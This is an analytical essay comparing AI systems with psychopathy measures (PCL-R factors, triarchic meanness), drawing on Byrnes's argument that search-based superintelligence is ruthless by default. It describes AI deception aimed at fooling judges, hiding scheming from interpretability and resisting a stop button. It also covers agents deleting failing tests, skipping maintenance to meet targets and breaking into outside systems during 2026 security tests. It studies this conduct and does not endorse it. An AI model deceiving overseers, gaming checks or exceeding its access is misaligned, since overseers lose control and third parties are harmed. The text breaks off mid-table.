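An AI agent that deceives a supplier to save money gains at the supplier's expense, and most people would call a person mean for doing the same. Patrick and colleagues describe meanness as seeking one's own satisfaction without regard for other people and at their expense. By this description, a mean person both lacks regard for others and acts at their expense, which requires a motive as well as a lack of scruple.

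### Coldness without exploitation

Patrick and colleagues contrast meanness with social withdrawal. Both withdrawn and mean people may feel little affection, but withdrawn people passively disengage from others, whereas mean people actively exploit them. A man who wants no friends could spend his life mending clocks alone and never hurt anyone. Another man who feels just as little affection, but wants money and enjoys winning, might marry a widow for her house.

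According to Lowman and colleagues, researchers think meanness reflects a low capacity for affiliation, or forming bonds with other people. If a low capacity for affiliation were enough to make someone mean, the clock-mender would be mean. Clinicians have long recognised people rather like him and say they have a schizoid personality, which is different from schizophrenia.

ICD-11, the current edition of the World Health Organization's disease classification, describes personality disorders mainly by their severity and by broad traits. One of these traits is detachment, which Bach and First (2018) define in *Application of the ICD-11 classification of personality disorders* as a tendency to keep a social and emotional distance from others. In a table that translates the older diagnoses into the new traits, they describe schizoid people as aloof and unexpressive, with no enjoyment of intimacy,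 little reaction to good or bad events and a limited capacity for pleasure.

*Practical implications of ICD-11 personality disorder classifications*, a 2024 paper, offers a similar translation. It defines "negative affectivity" as a tendency to feel unpleasant emotions often and intensely, and "dissociality" as disregard for other people's rights and feelings.

| Older diagnosis | ICD-11 traits |
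|---|---|
| Schizoid | detachment; low negative affectivity |
| Antisocial | dissociality; disinhibition; low negative affectivity |
| Paranoid | detachment; negative affectivity; dissociality |

The only trait the schizoid and antisocial types share is a low level of unpleasant emotion. The schizoid type is detached but not dissocial, and the antisocial type is the reverse. The paranoid type is both detached and dissocial and has plenty of unpleasant emotion, so people do not have to be unemotional to treat others badly.

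These tables translate definitions and do not measure how schizoid people treat others. ICD-11 also lists lack of empathy under dissociality, so schizoid people may have more compassion than they show. They are therefore a good example of people without much affection or emotion, but a weaker example of people without compassion. Even someone with no compassion would still need a reason to exploit others.

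The TriPM's meanness statements measure the two halves of meanness, callousness and aggression, without separating them, so a high score usually reflects both. Studies that link meanness scores to harm therefore provide little evidence about the effect of callousness alone.

A person who doesn't care about others usually has a motive to exploit them, because nearly everyone wants money, sex, status or excitement. An AI without feelings lacks such wants, so something else would have to drive it to exploit anyone.

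### Byrnes's argument

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, proposes that the drive to exploit others would come from the way a very capable AI finds its actions. He expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, to lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goals, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he told Liron that "sociopath" was "not a technical term" but an intuition he found useful.

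Byrnes argues that an AI that could found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences without help, could not be choosing its actions at random. He thinks only two explanations for how it finds actions that work are plausible in practice.

One is search, in which the system has something like desires about the future and looks for actions that will fulfil them. Byrnes calls this "consequentialism", meaning a family of algorithms and not the ethical theory. The family includes planning with a model of the world and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. He told Liron that people do both. Someone who avoids the stove after burning a hand on it has learned by reinforcement, while someone who puts on oven gloves because they foresee the burn has planned.

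The other explanation is imitation. Developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do, and the system then does it. Byrnes believes LLMs get nearly all their abilities this way, from the early training stage in which they learn to predict human text.

Byrnes thinks search is ruthless by default because its whole purpose is to find whatever raises the score. If a powerful search is told that it is good for a person to be happy, it may settle on drugging the person by force, since that makes happiness most certain. If it is told that lying is bad, it may learn instead that getting caught lying is bad. Byrnes says that people who built such systems in the 2010s know this tendency from experience. A system that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because most of the people it copies are not ruthless.

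Finally, Byrnes argues that if LLMs go on relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have already worked out, and somebody will eventually build a different kind of superintelligence that relies on search. If somebody does get LLMs that far, it will be by giving them the full power of search. Either way, in his view, the superintelligence will be ruthless unless researchers first invent a way to prevent it.

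### Why missing feelings do not explain the ruthlessness

None of these steps depends on the AI lacking feelings. If a searching AI felt hope when its plans went well and dread when they failed, it would still pick the action with the highest score, and the dread might make it try harder. On Byrnes's account, an imitating AI that felt nothing would still be fairly mild, because it copies fairly mild people.

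Liron illustrates the same point with a simple example from a presentation by Jaan Tallinn. A robot on a grid has to push boxes to a finish line, and a human holds a remote control with a stop button. A search through the possible routes finds that running over the human raises the robot's score, because nobody can then stop it. The robot has no opinion of the human, and a robot that loved reaching the finish line would take the same route.

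Byrnes's account of people does involve feelings. He thinks that human brains also work by reinforcement and planning, and that evolution gave most people social instincts that keep them from being ruthless, such as wanting to be kind to friends and to impress others. He considers these instincts part of the brain's "reward function", which determines what counts as success. Someone who lost them would probably become more ruthless. But the instincts restrain people by making other people's welfare count, and Byrnes is looking for a reward function that would do the same in an AI. His argument doesn't settle whether the AI would also have to feel anything.

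Nerantzi's "amoral calculators" are ruthless in much the same way, but she emphasises their lack of moral emotions, while Byrnes emphasises the system's objective. His account is more useful to engineers because developers can at least change a system's objective, whereas nobody knows how to make it feel guilt.

### Is search the only way to superintelligence?

Several commenters on Byrnes's post doubted that search and imitation are the only options. Byrnes concedes that conventional programming can also achieve impressive things, but doubts that it could produce superintelligence. He says that if there were another plausible approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a reasonable guess about current research, but weak support for a claim about every future method.

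A more specific objection is that people invented writing without any examples to copy, so a perfect imitator of people should be able to invent things too. Byrnes replies by imagining millions of LLMs sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asking whether they would create new sciences, as humanity did. He thinks today's kind of LLM could not, because it can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to create a subject nobody has written about.

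To make progress in the box, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes says, errors would build up until they were talking nonsense. If they kept what worked, they would be selecting by results, which is search again. Over the centuries, the effect of the original human text would fade as the effect of selection grew. The thought experiment is a good argument that long, unsupervised invention needs some test of success, but it is less clear that the test must be a single score with no room for anything else. Human scientists also keep what works, and most of them remain decent people.

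Byrnes's claim that imitation explains what present LLMs can do depends more on evidence. Companies increasingly follow imitation with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. One commenter thought this should make him less sure of his claim. Byrnes told Liron about a paper in which models without such training could usually find the answers that trained models gave within about a thousand attempts. Picking one attempt in a thousand takes about ten bits of information, because 2^10 is 1,024. He estimates that imitation contributes hundreds or thousands of bits, since a model with random settings would practically never produce the right answer. He also warns that researchers outside the companies may not know the best current methods. This part of his argument is the most likely to go out of date as companies add more reinforcement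 learning.

He describes two results that would count against his view. He would "definitely" feel confused if a company skipped human text entirely, trained a model only by reinforcement on checkable tasks, and got something that was not psychopathic. He would probably feel confused if a model was still not psychopathic after so much reinforcement training that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. He adds that feeling confused is weaker than changing his mind.

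Another commenter complained that Byrnes had picked a hypothetical system because it was worrying and ignored the systems that exist. Byrnes argues elsewhere in the discussion that AI able to invent and run things independently would be so valuable that someone will build it unless others stop them by force. That demand is a good reason to expect attempts, but it doesn't show which design will succeed.

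### Can a system search without being ruthless?

The most obvious counterexample is people, who plan, learn from results and have built a civilisation, though most of them are not sociopaths. Byrnes agrees, and takes this as evidence that a solution probably exists. He is not certain, because a kind disposition might depend on growing up in a human body among other people, which would be impractical to arrange for an AI. But once he grants that some searching minds are kind, much of the argument depends on the words "by default". The conclusion is then about what happens if developers fail to add something, and how alarming it is depends on how hard that would be to add.

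One commenter proposed having other, equally capable AIs judge a system's behaviour and penalise deceit. He compared this with human evolution, in which people did better if others thought them trustworthy. He argued that if he only pretended to care about his friends and exploited them whenever he could, they would notice and he would have fewer close friends.

Byrnes answers that a clever ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for a kind one, so training that rewards good behaviour will not favour real kindness over a careful imitation. He also denies that keeping up a false story is hard, since people easily switch between talking about the events of a television drama and talking about its actors. He thinks lying exhausts people emotionally but takes little mental effort.

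If he is right about this, a lack of feeling would matter after all, because an AI without feelings would not feel the strain that makes long deceptions unpleasant for most people. It would still need a reason to deceive. And the copying argument shows only that ruthless and kind agents could behave alike while the judges are watching. How differently they behave overall depends on how often they can act unwatched, which human supervisors can partly control. The commenter pointed out that developers can see everything an AI does and may be able to examine its internal workings. Byrnes expects them to find scheming if they look, but he fears that training the AI until the signs disappeared would teach it to hide its thoughts.

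A second proposal is to keep training the AI's character while it learns. Its supporter thought this was more than 50 per cent likely to work for AI based on LLMs, but was less confident about superintelligence. He noted that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes doubts that the comparison holds. He argues that character training works now because a model has learned from human text that people who promise to be honest usually are. The further new learning takes the model from that text, the less reason we have to expect the promise to have the same effect. If developers used a fixed judge instead, a powerful learner would find ways to fool it.

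A third commenter observed that a planner scores its own internal picture of the world, not the world itself, and that this picture could include concepts such as obedience or keeping promises. A long search might find plans that merely look obedient in the picture. But an agent that fooled itself in this way about ordinary matters would fail at ordinary tasks, so engineers would have to solve the problem to build a capable agent. This is a promising reply to Byrnes, but a mistake about what obedience means is harder to correct than one about how much weight a bridge can bear. The second mistake is obvious when the bridge falls down, but an agent can be wrong about obedience without anything going wrong from its point of view, so somebody else has to notice.

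Some commenters hoped that other people and AIs would avoid ruthless systems, or that customers would refuse to buy them. Byrnes replies that a ruthless AI would cooperate whenever that was to its advantage. He also expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, which would leave no trustworthy ones to form an alliance. His first reply is strong, because customers would see only how the AI behaves while good behaviour is to its advantage. In his second, he assumes the conclusion his critics dispute.

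Byrnes gives good reasons to expect that strong search with a carelessly chosen objective will harm people. He gives weaker reasons to think that developers cannot include people's welfare in the objective, or that such search is the only route to superintelligence.

### Indifference and cruelty

Whether harm comes from malice or indifference may matter little to the victim. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that humans have wiped out many species they liked, because they wanted to use the animals' habitats for something else. An indifferent agent with great power and an ambitious goal could treat people the same way. It could also harm far more people than a cruel person, who usually has particular victims and limited means.

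An indifferent agent should be easier to restrain than a cruel person, as long as it is weak enough for others to influence. It harms people only when this helps with something else, so it will stop if a fine or a better alternative makes the harm no longer worthwhile. A man who enjoys humiliating his wife may go on doing it even if he loses his job as a result. Deterring him takes a larger penalty, because it has to outweigh the pleasure as well as any other gain.

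Cruelty could also lead to a worse outcome than indifference. Another commenter thought that a sadist who controlled the future might create permanent suffering, which could be worse than death. An indifferent agent would have no reason to keep people suffering unless the suffering, or something that caused it, was useful. For example, factory farmers rarely hate chickens, but large numbers of chickens suffer for as long as people want cheap meat.

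One commenter doubted Byrnes's assumption that nearly all minds so far have not been ruthless sociopaths, and listed examples of human callousness including factory farming, Caesar's conquest of Gaul and Belgian rule in the Congo. Byrnes replied that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not a ruthless sociopath in the ordinary sense. He imagined an elderly woman, snowed in with her dying daughter, who could comfort her, wash the dishes or torture her out of curiosity without anyone ever finding out. He predicted that more than 90 per cent of mothers would comfort the daughter. The commenter accepted that such care exists but thought it was often too weak to outweigh other incentives. Both seem to be right, which suggests that affection mainly protects the people it is directed at, and that an AI with warm feelings towards its makers could still exploit everyone else.

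The indifferent agent lacks several parts of meanness. It has no contempt, because contempt involves looking down on someone, and the agent considers people only as help or hindrance. It gets no pleasure or sense of power from cruelty. It need not even seek its own satisfaction, since in Byrnes's example of forced drugging the AI's goal is the victim's happiness. "Ruthless" is therefore a better word for it than "mean", and a high score for meanness on a questionnaire would misrepresent its motives.

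### Ruthlessness in the three test cases

The chess engine finds its moves by search and is as single-minded as any system Byrnes describes. It will give up its queen to win, and its opponent's distress has no effect on its moves. But it considers only chess moves, so it can exploit a weak pawn structure but not the person it is playing. Byrnes is content for ruthless programs to play chess or design computer chips. He jokes that A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, is "maniacally obsessed" with its task. Search without feelings is harmless in these cases because the programs have no harmful actions to choose from.

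An AI assistant without feelings gets its behaviour mainly from human text, which contains a great deal of kindness but also villains, fraudsters and bullies. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites evidence that further training leads an LLM to adopt a coherent persona, and that the text it first learned from affects which personas it is likely to adopt. The paper raises the possibility that if developers train an AI only to do as it is told, whatever the wider consequences, the closest match in that text might be a sociopath. The AI might then conclude that it doesn't care about people and seek power.

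Forethought is unsure how persuasive this is. Human writing also contains other obedient characters, such as the conscientious clerk who would be horrified to learn that his work had hurt someone, and training a model to refuse harmful requests makes the sociopath a poorer match. But if it did happen, the assistant would be the only one of the three machines likely to express contempt, or pleasure in cruelty, because it could have learned how from people. It could be unpleasant or dangerous without feeling either.

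The months-long agent comes closest to the active half of meanness. Paying a factory's suppliers late is indifference. The agent would be exploiting them if it then worked out which ones had no other customers and demanded a discount from those alone. It would do this to save money, without ill will towards anybody.

The agent's makers could try to prevent this with a rule against taking advantage of dependent suppliers. Forethought favours virtues, rules and simple habits over broad goals, because an AI that isn't pursuing a particular outcome has less reason to seek power. Byrnes would worry that the agent's search would turn the rule into one against getting caught. That is likely if the rule only penalises breaches that an auditor discovers. It is less likely if the agent rules out such deals before it compares costs, though it might still find one that its makers had not thought of,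 such as disputing every invoice until the supplier offers a discount unasked.

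## Impulsivity and the antisocial way of life

An agent that disputes every invoice until a supplier gives in shows a patience that most people who pass Hare's cutoff lack. High scorers on Factor 2 quit jobs on a whim, run up debts, lose their tempers and break parole. The published comparisons between AI and psychopaths leave out Factor 2, although it can add more points to a PCL-R score than Factor 1 can.

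Hare and Neumann (2009), in *Psychopathy*, consider both factors essential. They describe the typical psychopath as someone with persistently high scores on both, and they object when researchers call Factor 1 "psychopathy" and treat Factor 2 as a separate condition. Their main reasons are the strong correlation between the factors and the evidence for a common genetic factor. These are good reasons for keeping the factors together in people, but a machine has no genes, so this evidence gives no reason to expect that a machine with the Factor 1 traits would also have the Factor 2 traits.

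### Where Factor 2 and disinhibition differ

Disinhibition and Factor 2 differ in content, although disinhibition correlated at nearly 0.7 with both the lifestyle and the antisocial facet in the Swedish prisons. The table compares the checklist items with the features that Pasion and colleagues list for the triarchic traits.

| Feature | Factor 2 of the PCL-R | Triarchic model |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without thinking | impulsivity | disinhibition |
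| Poor planning | lack of realistic long-term goals | disinhibition |
| Unreliability | irresponsibility | disinhibition |
| Bad temper | poor control of behaviour | disinhibition |
| Boredom and thrill-seeking | need for stimulation | meanness and boldness |
| Living off others | parasitic way of life | closest to meanness |
| Early trouble and a criminal record | four of the five antisocial items | not a defining feature |
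| Drug and alcohol problems | no item of its own | disinhibition |
| Badly regulated unpleasant emotion | only as bad temper | disinhibition |

An AI without feelings would lack part of both Factor 2 and disinhibition. Factor 2 covers more of a person's life history, including juvenile delinquency, and the AI has had no youth. Disinhibition covers more about emotion, including poor regulation of unpleasant emotions, which the AI does not have.

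Pasion and colleagues also looked for the mental abilities behind each trait. One test required the men to keep updating what they held in mind. A white square appeared in one position after another on a three-by-three grid, and they had to signal whenever its position matched the one two turns earlier. Another test measured whether they could suppress an automatic response. They saw the names of colours printed in the wrong ink, such as "red" in blue, and had to name the ink colour.

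Among the men, disinhibition predicted worse performance on the grid but did not predict results on the ink test, even though the ink test seems to measure restraint directly. The effect was small, as the three traits together explained at most about a tenth of the variation in either test. Still, it suggests that some of what looks like weak restraint in people may be a failure to keep track of what they were doing, which can also happen in software that feels nothing.

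### Which items could apply to software?

Some of the twelve checklist items outside Factor 1 make sense only for someone with a human life story, and some only for someone with appetites.

| What the item depends on | Items | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| A human biography | early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility; many short-term marital relationships | 10 |
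| Appetites | need for stimulation or proneness to boredom; parasitic way of life; promiscuous sexual behaviour | 6 |
| Conduct that software could also show | impulsivity; irresponsibility; lack of realistic long-term goals; poor control of behaviour | 8 |

A few of these placements are debatable. Criminal versatility depends on a criminal record, which an AI agent would not have even if it committed fraud, trespass and theft, because courts do not charge software. The item is also a late addition to Factor 2. The original nine-item version, set out in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised*, did not include it.

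A parasitic way of life is a similar case, because an AI runs on electricity that other people pay for but, without feelings, has no preference for living that way. Poor control of behaviour belongs in the last row only if the term is read broadly, since the adolescent version of the checklist calls it "poor anger control". Software could show at most the outward part, by doing something that a restraint should have prevented.

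Psychologists have rewritten items that did not fit the people being rated. The adolescent version replaces "many short-term marital relationships" with "unstable interpersonal relationships", since few teenagers have been through several marriages. Adolescents are similar enough to adults for researchers to check that the new items work like the old ones, and Hare and Neumann report a good deal of work that did so. Psychologists could also rewrite items for machines, but there is no comparable population of machines in which anyone has shown that, say, abandoning tasks goes together with lying.

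### What an AI could score

Factor 1 contributes at most 16 points, so a person needs at least 14 more from the other twelve items to reach 30. Even with maximum scores for sexual behaviour and marriages, they need at least 10 of the 20 points in Factor 2. To reach the lower cutoff of 25, they need at least 9 points from the other twelve items.

The violent offenders in *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* had a mean total score of 17.52. A being that fully had every Factor 1 trait and no others would score slightly below that average. One with only the four affective traits would score less than half of it.

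Ismail and Looman (2016), in *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised*, studied 178 male sex offenders in Ontario. Two clinicians had rated each man at different times. At the first rating, the men averaged 24.3 points, with 9.5 from Factor 1 and 12.6 from Factor 2.

An AI with full marks on Factor 1 and on the four items in the last row of the table would be charming, dishonest, remorseless, reckless and unreliable, with no realistic plans and poor self-control. If the eight items that cannot apply to it count as 0, it scores 24, which is below both cutoffs. It would not be classed as a psychopath even with the highest score available to it, because the other items require a human history, such as a childhood, a marriage or time in prison. Its low score therefore reflects how the instrument is designed more than what the machine is like.

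A 0 for juvenile delinquency would also be as misleading as a 0 for the chess engine's remorse, because an AI never had an adolescence. Hare and Neumann insist that items must be scored by the criteria in the manual "or not scored at all", so a rater should leave these eight items unscored.

When raters leave items out, they often prorate the total, which means scaling it up as though the missing items would have resembled the others. With *n* items scored, the formula is:

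prorated total = 40 × points awarded ÷ 2*n*

If a rater could score an AI on 12 items, the rater would divide its points by 24 and multiply by 40. Leaving out the other eight items this way would make the score two-thirds higher than counting them as 0.

| Imagined AI | Total if the eight items count as 0 | Total if the rater prorates |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks on the affective items only | 8 | 13.3 |
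| Full marks on all of Factor 1 only | 16 | 26.7 |
| Full marks on Factor 1 and the four software items | 24 | 40 |

Each row describes the same AI in both columns. Yet the AI in the bottom row goes from below every cutoff to the maximum score, and the one in the middle row passes the cutoff of 25 but not the cutoff of 30. Anyone who reports an AI's "psychopathy score" therefore has to explain how they handled the items that did not apply.

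Prorating is reasonable when a few items are missing. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* used it. Of the 804 men, 798 had complete scores for the Factor 1 items, but only 617 had them for Factor 2. One likely reason is that a man who has never been on parole can't be scored on whether he broke its terms. *The Maltreatment–Aggression Link among Prosecuted Males* notes that the manual also explains how to correct the separate facet and factor scores when items are missing.

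The method gets worse as more items go missing, so it needs a limit. According to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, the limit is two missing items for the PCL:SV, the checklist's 12-item screening version. An equally strict limit for the full 20-item checklist would be three. The AI is missing eight, or 40 per cent, so a careful rater would not give it a total score even if that limit were doubled.

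The screening version would suit a machine much better. Its manual recommends it for use outside prisons and courts, because a rater can complete it without the subject's criminal record. It has no items on boredom, parasitic living, sex or marriage. Of its 12 items, only the two on antisocial behaviour in adolescence and adulthood would have to be left out, which is as many as the rules allow.

According to Hare and Neumann, a score of 18 out of 24 on this version is roughly equivalent to 30 on the full checklist. An AI with full marks on the six interpersonal and affective items, and 0 on impulsiveness, poor control, lack of goals and irresponsibility, would score 12 out of 20. Prorated to 24 points, that is 14.4. To reach 18, it would need 3 more points from those four items before prorating. So even on the version that most favours the comparison, an AI that is cold and charming would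 also have to be reckless or unreliable to score that high.

Another drawback of leaving out the biographical items is that an AI's score would lose the two items that raters judge most consistently and depend more heavily on the two that they judge least consistently. When Ismail and Looman compared the two ratings of each man, the clinicians agreed most on criminal versatility, followed by juvenile delinquency, which is unsurprising because a rater can score both largely by counting. They agreed least on pathological lying and failure to accept responsibility.

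The more a score depends on judgement, the more room there is for bias. Ismail and Looman describe an experiment in which 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists reviewed the same case files. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who believed the defence had. A company rating its own assistant would have at least as strong an interest in the result.

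### Impulsive behaviour without urges

Nerantzi compares AI only with psychopaths whose Factor 2 scores are mildly raised, arguing that a rational agent does not act on impulse. This argument has some merit. When a man spends the rent on drink or hits someone over an insult, craving or anger has overridden a plan he might otherwise have kept. An AI without feelings has neither, so it lacks one major source of impulsive behaviour.

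Damasio's patient Elliot became rash after he lost his emotions, which shows that a lack of emotion does not guarantee self-control. Damasio suspected that Elliot's cold reasoning kept him from giving different values to different options. An AI would not have that problem, because a program can assign a number to every option without feeling anything about it. But the AI could still be impulsive if its numbers favoured the near future too much, and a program can easily be built that way.

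Many learning programs value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. If each step of waiting cuts a reward's value by 10 per cent, a reward of 100 that is 20 steps away is worth 100 × 0.9^20, or about 12, and the program will take 15 now instead. If each step cuts the value by only 1 per cent, the same reward is worth about 82, and the program will wait. Someone who saw only their choices might call the first program impulsive and the second prudent, though they differ in only one setting.

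Even a chess engine can behave impulsively. One that examines too few moves ahead may grab a pawn and lose its queen for it. When it calculates that it will lose a piece, it may also throw away pawns in pointless attacks, because these push the loss beyond the last move it examines. Programmers call this the horizon effect. The engine is choosing the best result within the moves it examines, though the same play would look like panic in a human.

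An agent without feelings that runs a factory for months could be short-sighted simply because its owners judge it by each month's costs. Late in the month, it might skip maintenance on a press to meet its target, even though the press is then likely to break down the next month. A rater would see irresponsibility and poor planning, but the agent would have done exactly what its objective rewarded. Its owners could correct the behavior by judging costs over five years. Impulsivity is rarely so easy to correct in a person, who often knows that he will regret what he is doing.

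Shortcuts to reward can produce similar behaviour. An assistant that is rewarded when the software it writes passes a set of tests may find it quicker to delete a failing test than to fix the fault. A student who copies answers because he can't be bothered to work them out behaves similarly, but the assistant is not lazy or bored. Unlike an impulsive student, it would take the shortcut even if finding it required a week of careful work.

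The grid test suggests one more source. An AI agent can take only a limited amount of text into account at a time, so on a long job it may lose an instruction it received at the start. An agent whose owners told it in March never to pay deposits might pay one in June. If a person did this, we might suspect that he had given in to a persuasive salesman, but the agent may have paid without any temptation, because the instruction was no longer in the text it was working from.

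An AI without feelings would not be impulsive in the sense of giving in to urges, but it could still be short-sighted and unreliable. That would depend on its objective, its memory and how far ahead it planned, and none of these follows from having no feelings.

### Long tasks and broken rules in 2026

The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is a partial measure of how well they plan. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could manage tasks of about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything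 longer.

A system that often completes two days' worth of skilled work has to keep to a plan and correct its mistakes, so it does not have the grossly poor planning that Factor 2 describes. But it still fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is only 16 hours, and METR could not yet test an agent that pursues one goal for months.

The same year, AI agents took a number of unauthorised actions, including breaking into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. These actions broke rules, which fits the antisocial facet, but it is less clear that they were impulsive. An impulsive offence is usually brief and badly prepared, and often does not benefit the offender. METR investigated one of the break-ins and reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had worked on it together, exchanging messages, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their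 test was scored. This looks purposeful, because so many agents cooperated and their aim was closely connected with their assigned task.

Some of the tests were wrongly configured, so an agent may have attacked a real system believing it was part of the exercise. That would be a factual mistake, not impulsiveness or a disregard for rules. An action can also be purposeful at each step but short-sighted as a whole. Burglars may plan a break-in for weeks without thinking about what will happen when the police find their fingerprints. Similarly, an agent might carry out a long, skilful attack to improve its score and give no weight to the likelihood that its developers would find out and restrict it.

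These explanations call for different precautions. If an agent acts rashly, its developers can make it check its plan before every irreversible step. If it has misunderstood where the test ends, they can mark the boundary more clearly. If it breaks in because doing so serves its objective, checking its plan would not stop it and might even improve the plan, so its developers would have to change the objective or block its access to the systems it could attack.

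## Which traits predict violence and reoffending

An AI without feelings is less likely to match Factor 2 than Factor 1, the other half of the checklist, because most Factor 2 items depend on appetites or a human past. Factor 2 also predicts reoffending better than Factor 1 does. Research on psychopaths should therefore worry us about AI mainly to the extent that Factor 1 contributes to the danger.

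Psychologists have a lot of evidence about which traits predict violence and reoffending, because courts, prisons and parole boards want to know who is likely to be violent. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of a Mexican prison, cites a review of nine British and American surveys in which the PCL-R was one of the two tools practitioners used most to assess the risk of violence.

### Reoffending and misconduct in prison

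A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *A Large-Scale Meta-Analysis Relating the Hare Measures of Psychopathy to Antisocial Conduct* (Leistico, Salekin and colleagues, 2007) combined 95 studies with 15,826 participants, most of them adults. Each study compared checklist scores with legal charges after release or with rule-breaking inside an institution.

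Leistico and colleagues report their results as *d*, the difference between the average scores of people who offended and people who did not, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. They found a *d* of 0.38 for Factor 1 and 0.60 for Factor 2, so the average offender scored higher than 65 per cent of the people who did not offend on Factor 1, and higher than 72 per cent of them on Factor 2. If the scores were unrelated to offending, both percentages would be 50.

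The total score had a *d* of 0.55, no better than Factor 2 alone, although that average comes from a larger set of studies. *Personality disorders and violence* quotes Lilienfeld and colleagues, who think reliance on total scores "is no longer defensible" because the parts of the scale are associated with very different personalities.

Leistico and colleagues also list results from earlier meta-analyses. Four of these give separate figures for any reoffending and for violent reoffending. They are by Hemphill and colleagues, Gendreau and colleagues, and Walters, plus one on adolescents by Edens and colleagues.

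| Meta-analysis | Any reoffending: Factor 1 | Any reoffending: Factor 2 | Violent reoffending: Factor 1 | Violent reoffending: Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemphill and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Gendreau and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Walters | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Edens and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Factor 2 is the better predictor in every row, but its lead is always smaller for violence than for reoffending in general. The four meta-analyses probably share many studies, so they don't confirm this independently. Still, they suggest that Factor 2 is especially good at predicting who will repeatedly commit offences of various kinds, and only moderately better than Factor 1 at predicting who will hurt people.

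These figures also flatter Factor 1, because people who are high on one factor tend to be high on the other. Leistico and colleagues put the correlation between the factors at about 0.5. A man with a high Factor 1 score is therefore more likely to reoffend partly because he probably has a high Factor 2 score too. A rough calculation can separate the two contributions. If offenders and non-offenders are equally numerous, the two effects correspond to correlations with later offending of about 0.19 for Factor 1 and 0.29 for Factor 2. The standard formula for two overlapping predictors then gives the contribution of each with the other held constant:

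Factor 1: (0.19 − 0.5 × 0.29) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.06

Factor 2: (0.29 − 0.5 × 0.19) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.26

The inputs are averages from different studies, so the results are only approximate. But they suggest that once we know an offender's Factor 2 score, his charm, lying and coldness add very little to the prediction. In a meta-analysis, Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) similarly found that the checklist's ability to predict violence came entirely from its measures of behaviour, not personality.

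Some researchers disagree. *Pharmacotherapy of Primary Impulsive Aggression in Violent Criminal Offenders* says that Factor 1 strongly predicts violence and dropping out of treatment, and notes that studies are inconsistent about which factor predicts violence better.

In *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*, Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020) analysed disciplinary reports on 385 men in a maximum-security prison. Factor 1 predicted the reports fairly strongly, with a standardised coefficient of 0.45, while Factor 2 did not predict them significantly. They did not find this surprising, because the men were such an antisocial group. If nearly everyone in a sample is impulsive and has a long record, those traits cannot explain why some of them cause more trouble than others.

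Their method also put Factor 2 at a disadvantage, because the model controlled for previous violence and youthful conduct problems, which are a large part of what Factor 2 measures. When Olver and colleagues instead sorted the same men into types, those high only on Factor 2 had clearly more reports for violence than those low on everything (*d* = 0.51). The difference was only slightly larger for men high on both factors (0.63).

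### Do the factors add or multiply?

Hare and Neumann have argued that coldness and antisocial habits are worse together than their separate effects would suggest. This is plausible, since an impulsive man might be less likely to stop after the first blow if he is also cold.

Suppose 10 per cent of men low on both factors later become violent, 13 per cent of those high only on Factor 1, and 30 per cent of those high only on Factor 2. If the effects simply add up, 33 per cent of men high on both will become violent (10 + 3 + 20), but the figure will be well above 33 if the coldness of Factor 1 amplifies the effect of the impulsiveness of Factor 2.

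Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues (2010) tested the idea in a meta-analysis, *Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact*, and found no amplification. Factor 1 and Factor 2 each predicted violence about equally well whether scores on the other were high or low.

An AI with only the Factor 1 traits would lack most of the risk associated with a typical psychopath. But the small risk associated with Factor 1 seems to remain when Factor 2 is low, so the result doesn't support the idea that coldness is dangerous only in impulsive people. Whether this holds for an AI is uncertain, because samples of offenders presumably contain few people with hardly any Factor 2 traits.

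### Sexual aggression

In *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, West, Du and colleagues (2025) meta-analyzed 117 samples with 41,009 adults, looking at the triarchic traits instead of the two factors. More than half of the samples came from prisons or similar settings. They defined sexual aggression as any method of obtaining sexual activity from someone who is unwilling or unable to consent. Overall psychopathy correlated with sexual aggression at 0.30, but it had practically no relation to child molestation alone (−0.08).

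Only two of the studies measured boldness, meanness and disinhibition directly, so West and colleagues estimated how much of each trait the other psychopathy scales contain. By their estimate, the PCL-R is about 32 per cent boldness, 36 per cent meanness and 32 per cent disinhibition. They then checked whether scales with more of a given trait correlated more strongly with sexual aggression.

| Trait | Expected correlation if the trait makes up 25 per cent of a scale | Expected correlation if it makes up 50 per cent |
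|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 0.28 | 0.20 |
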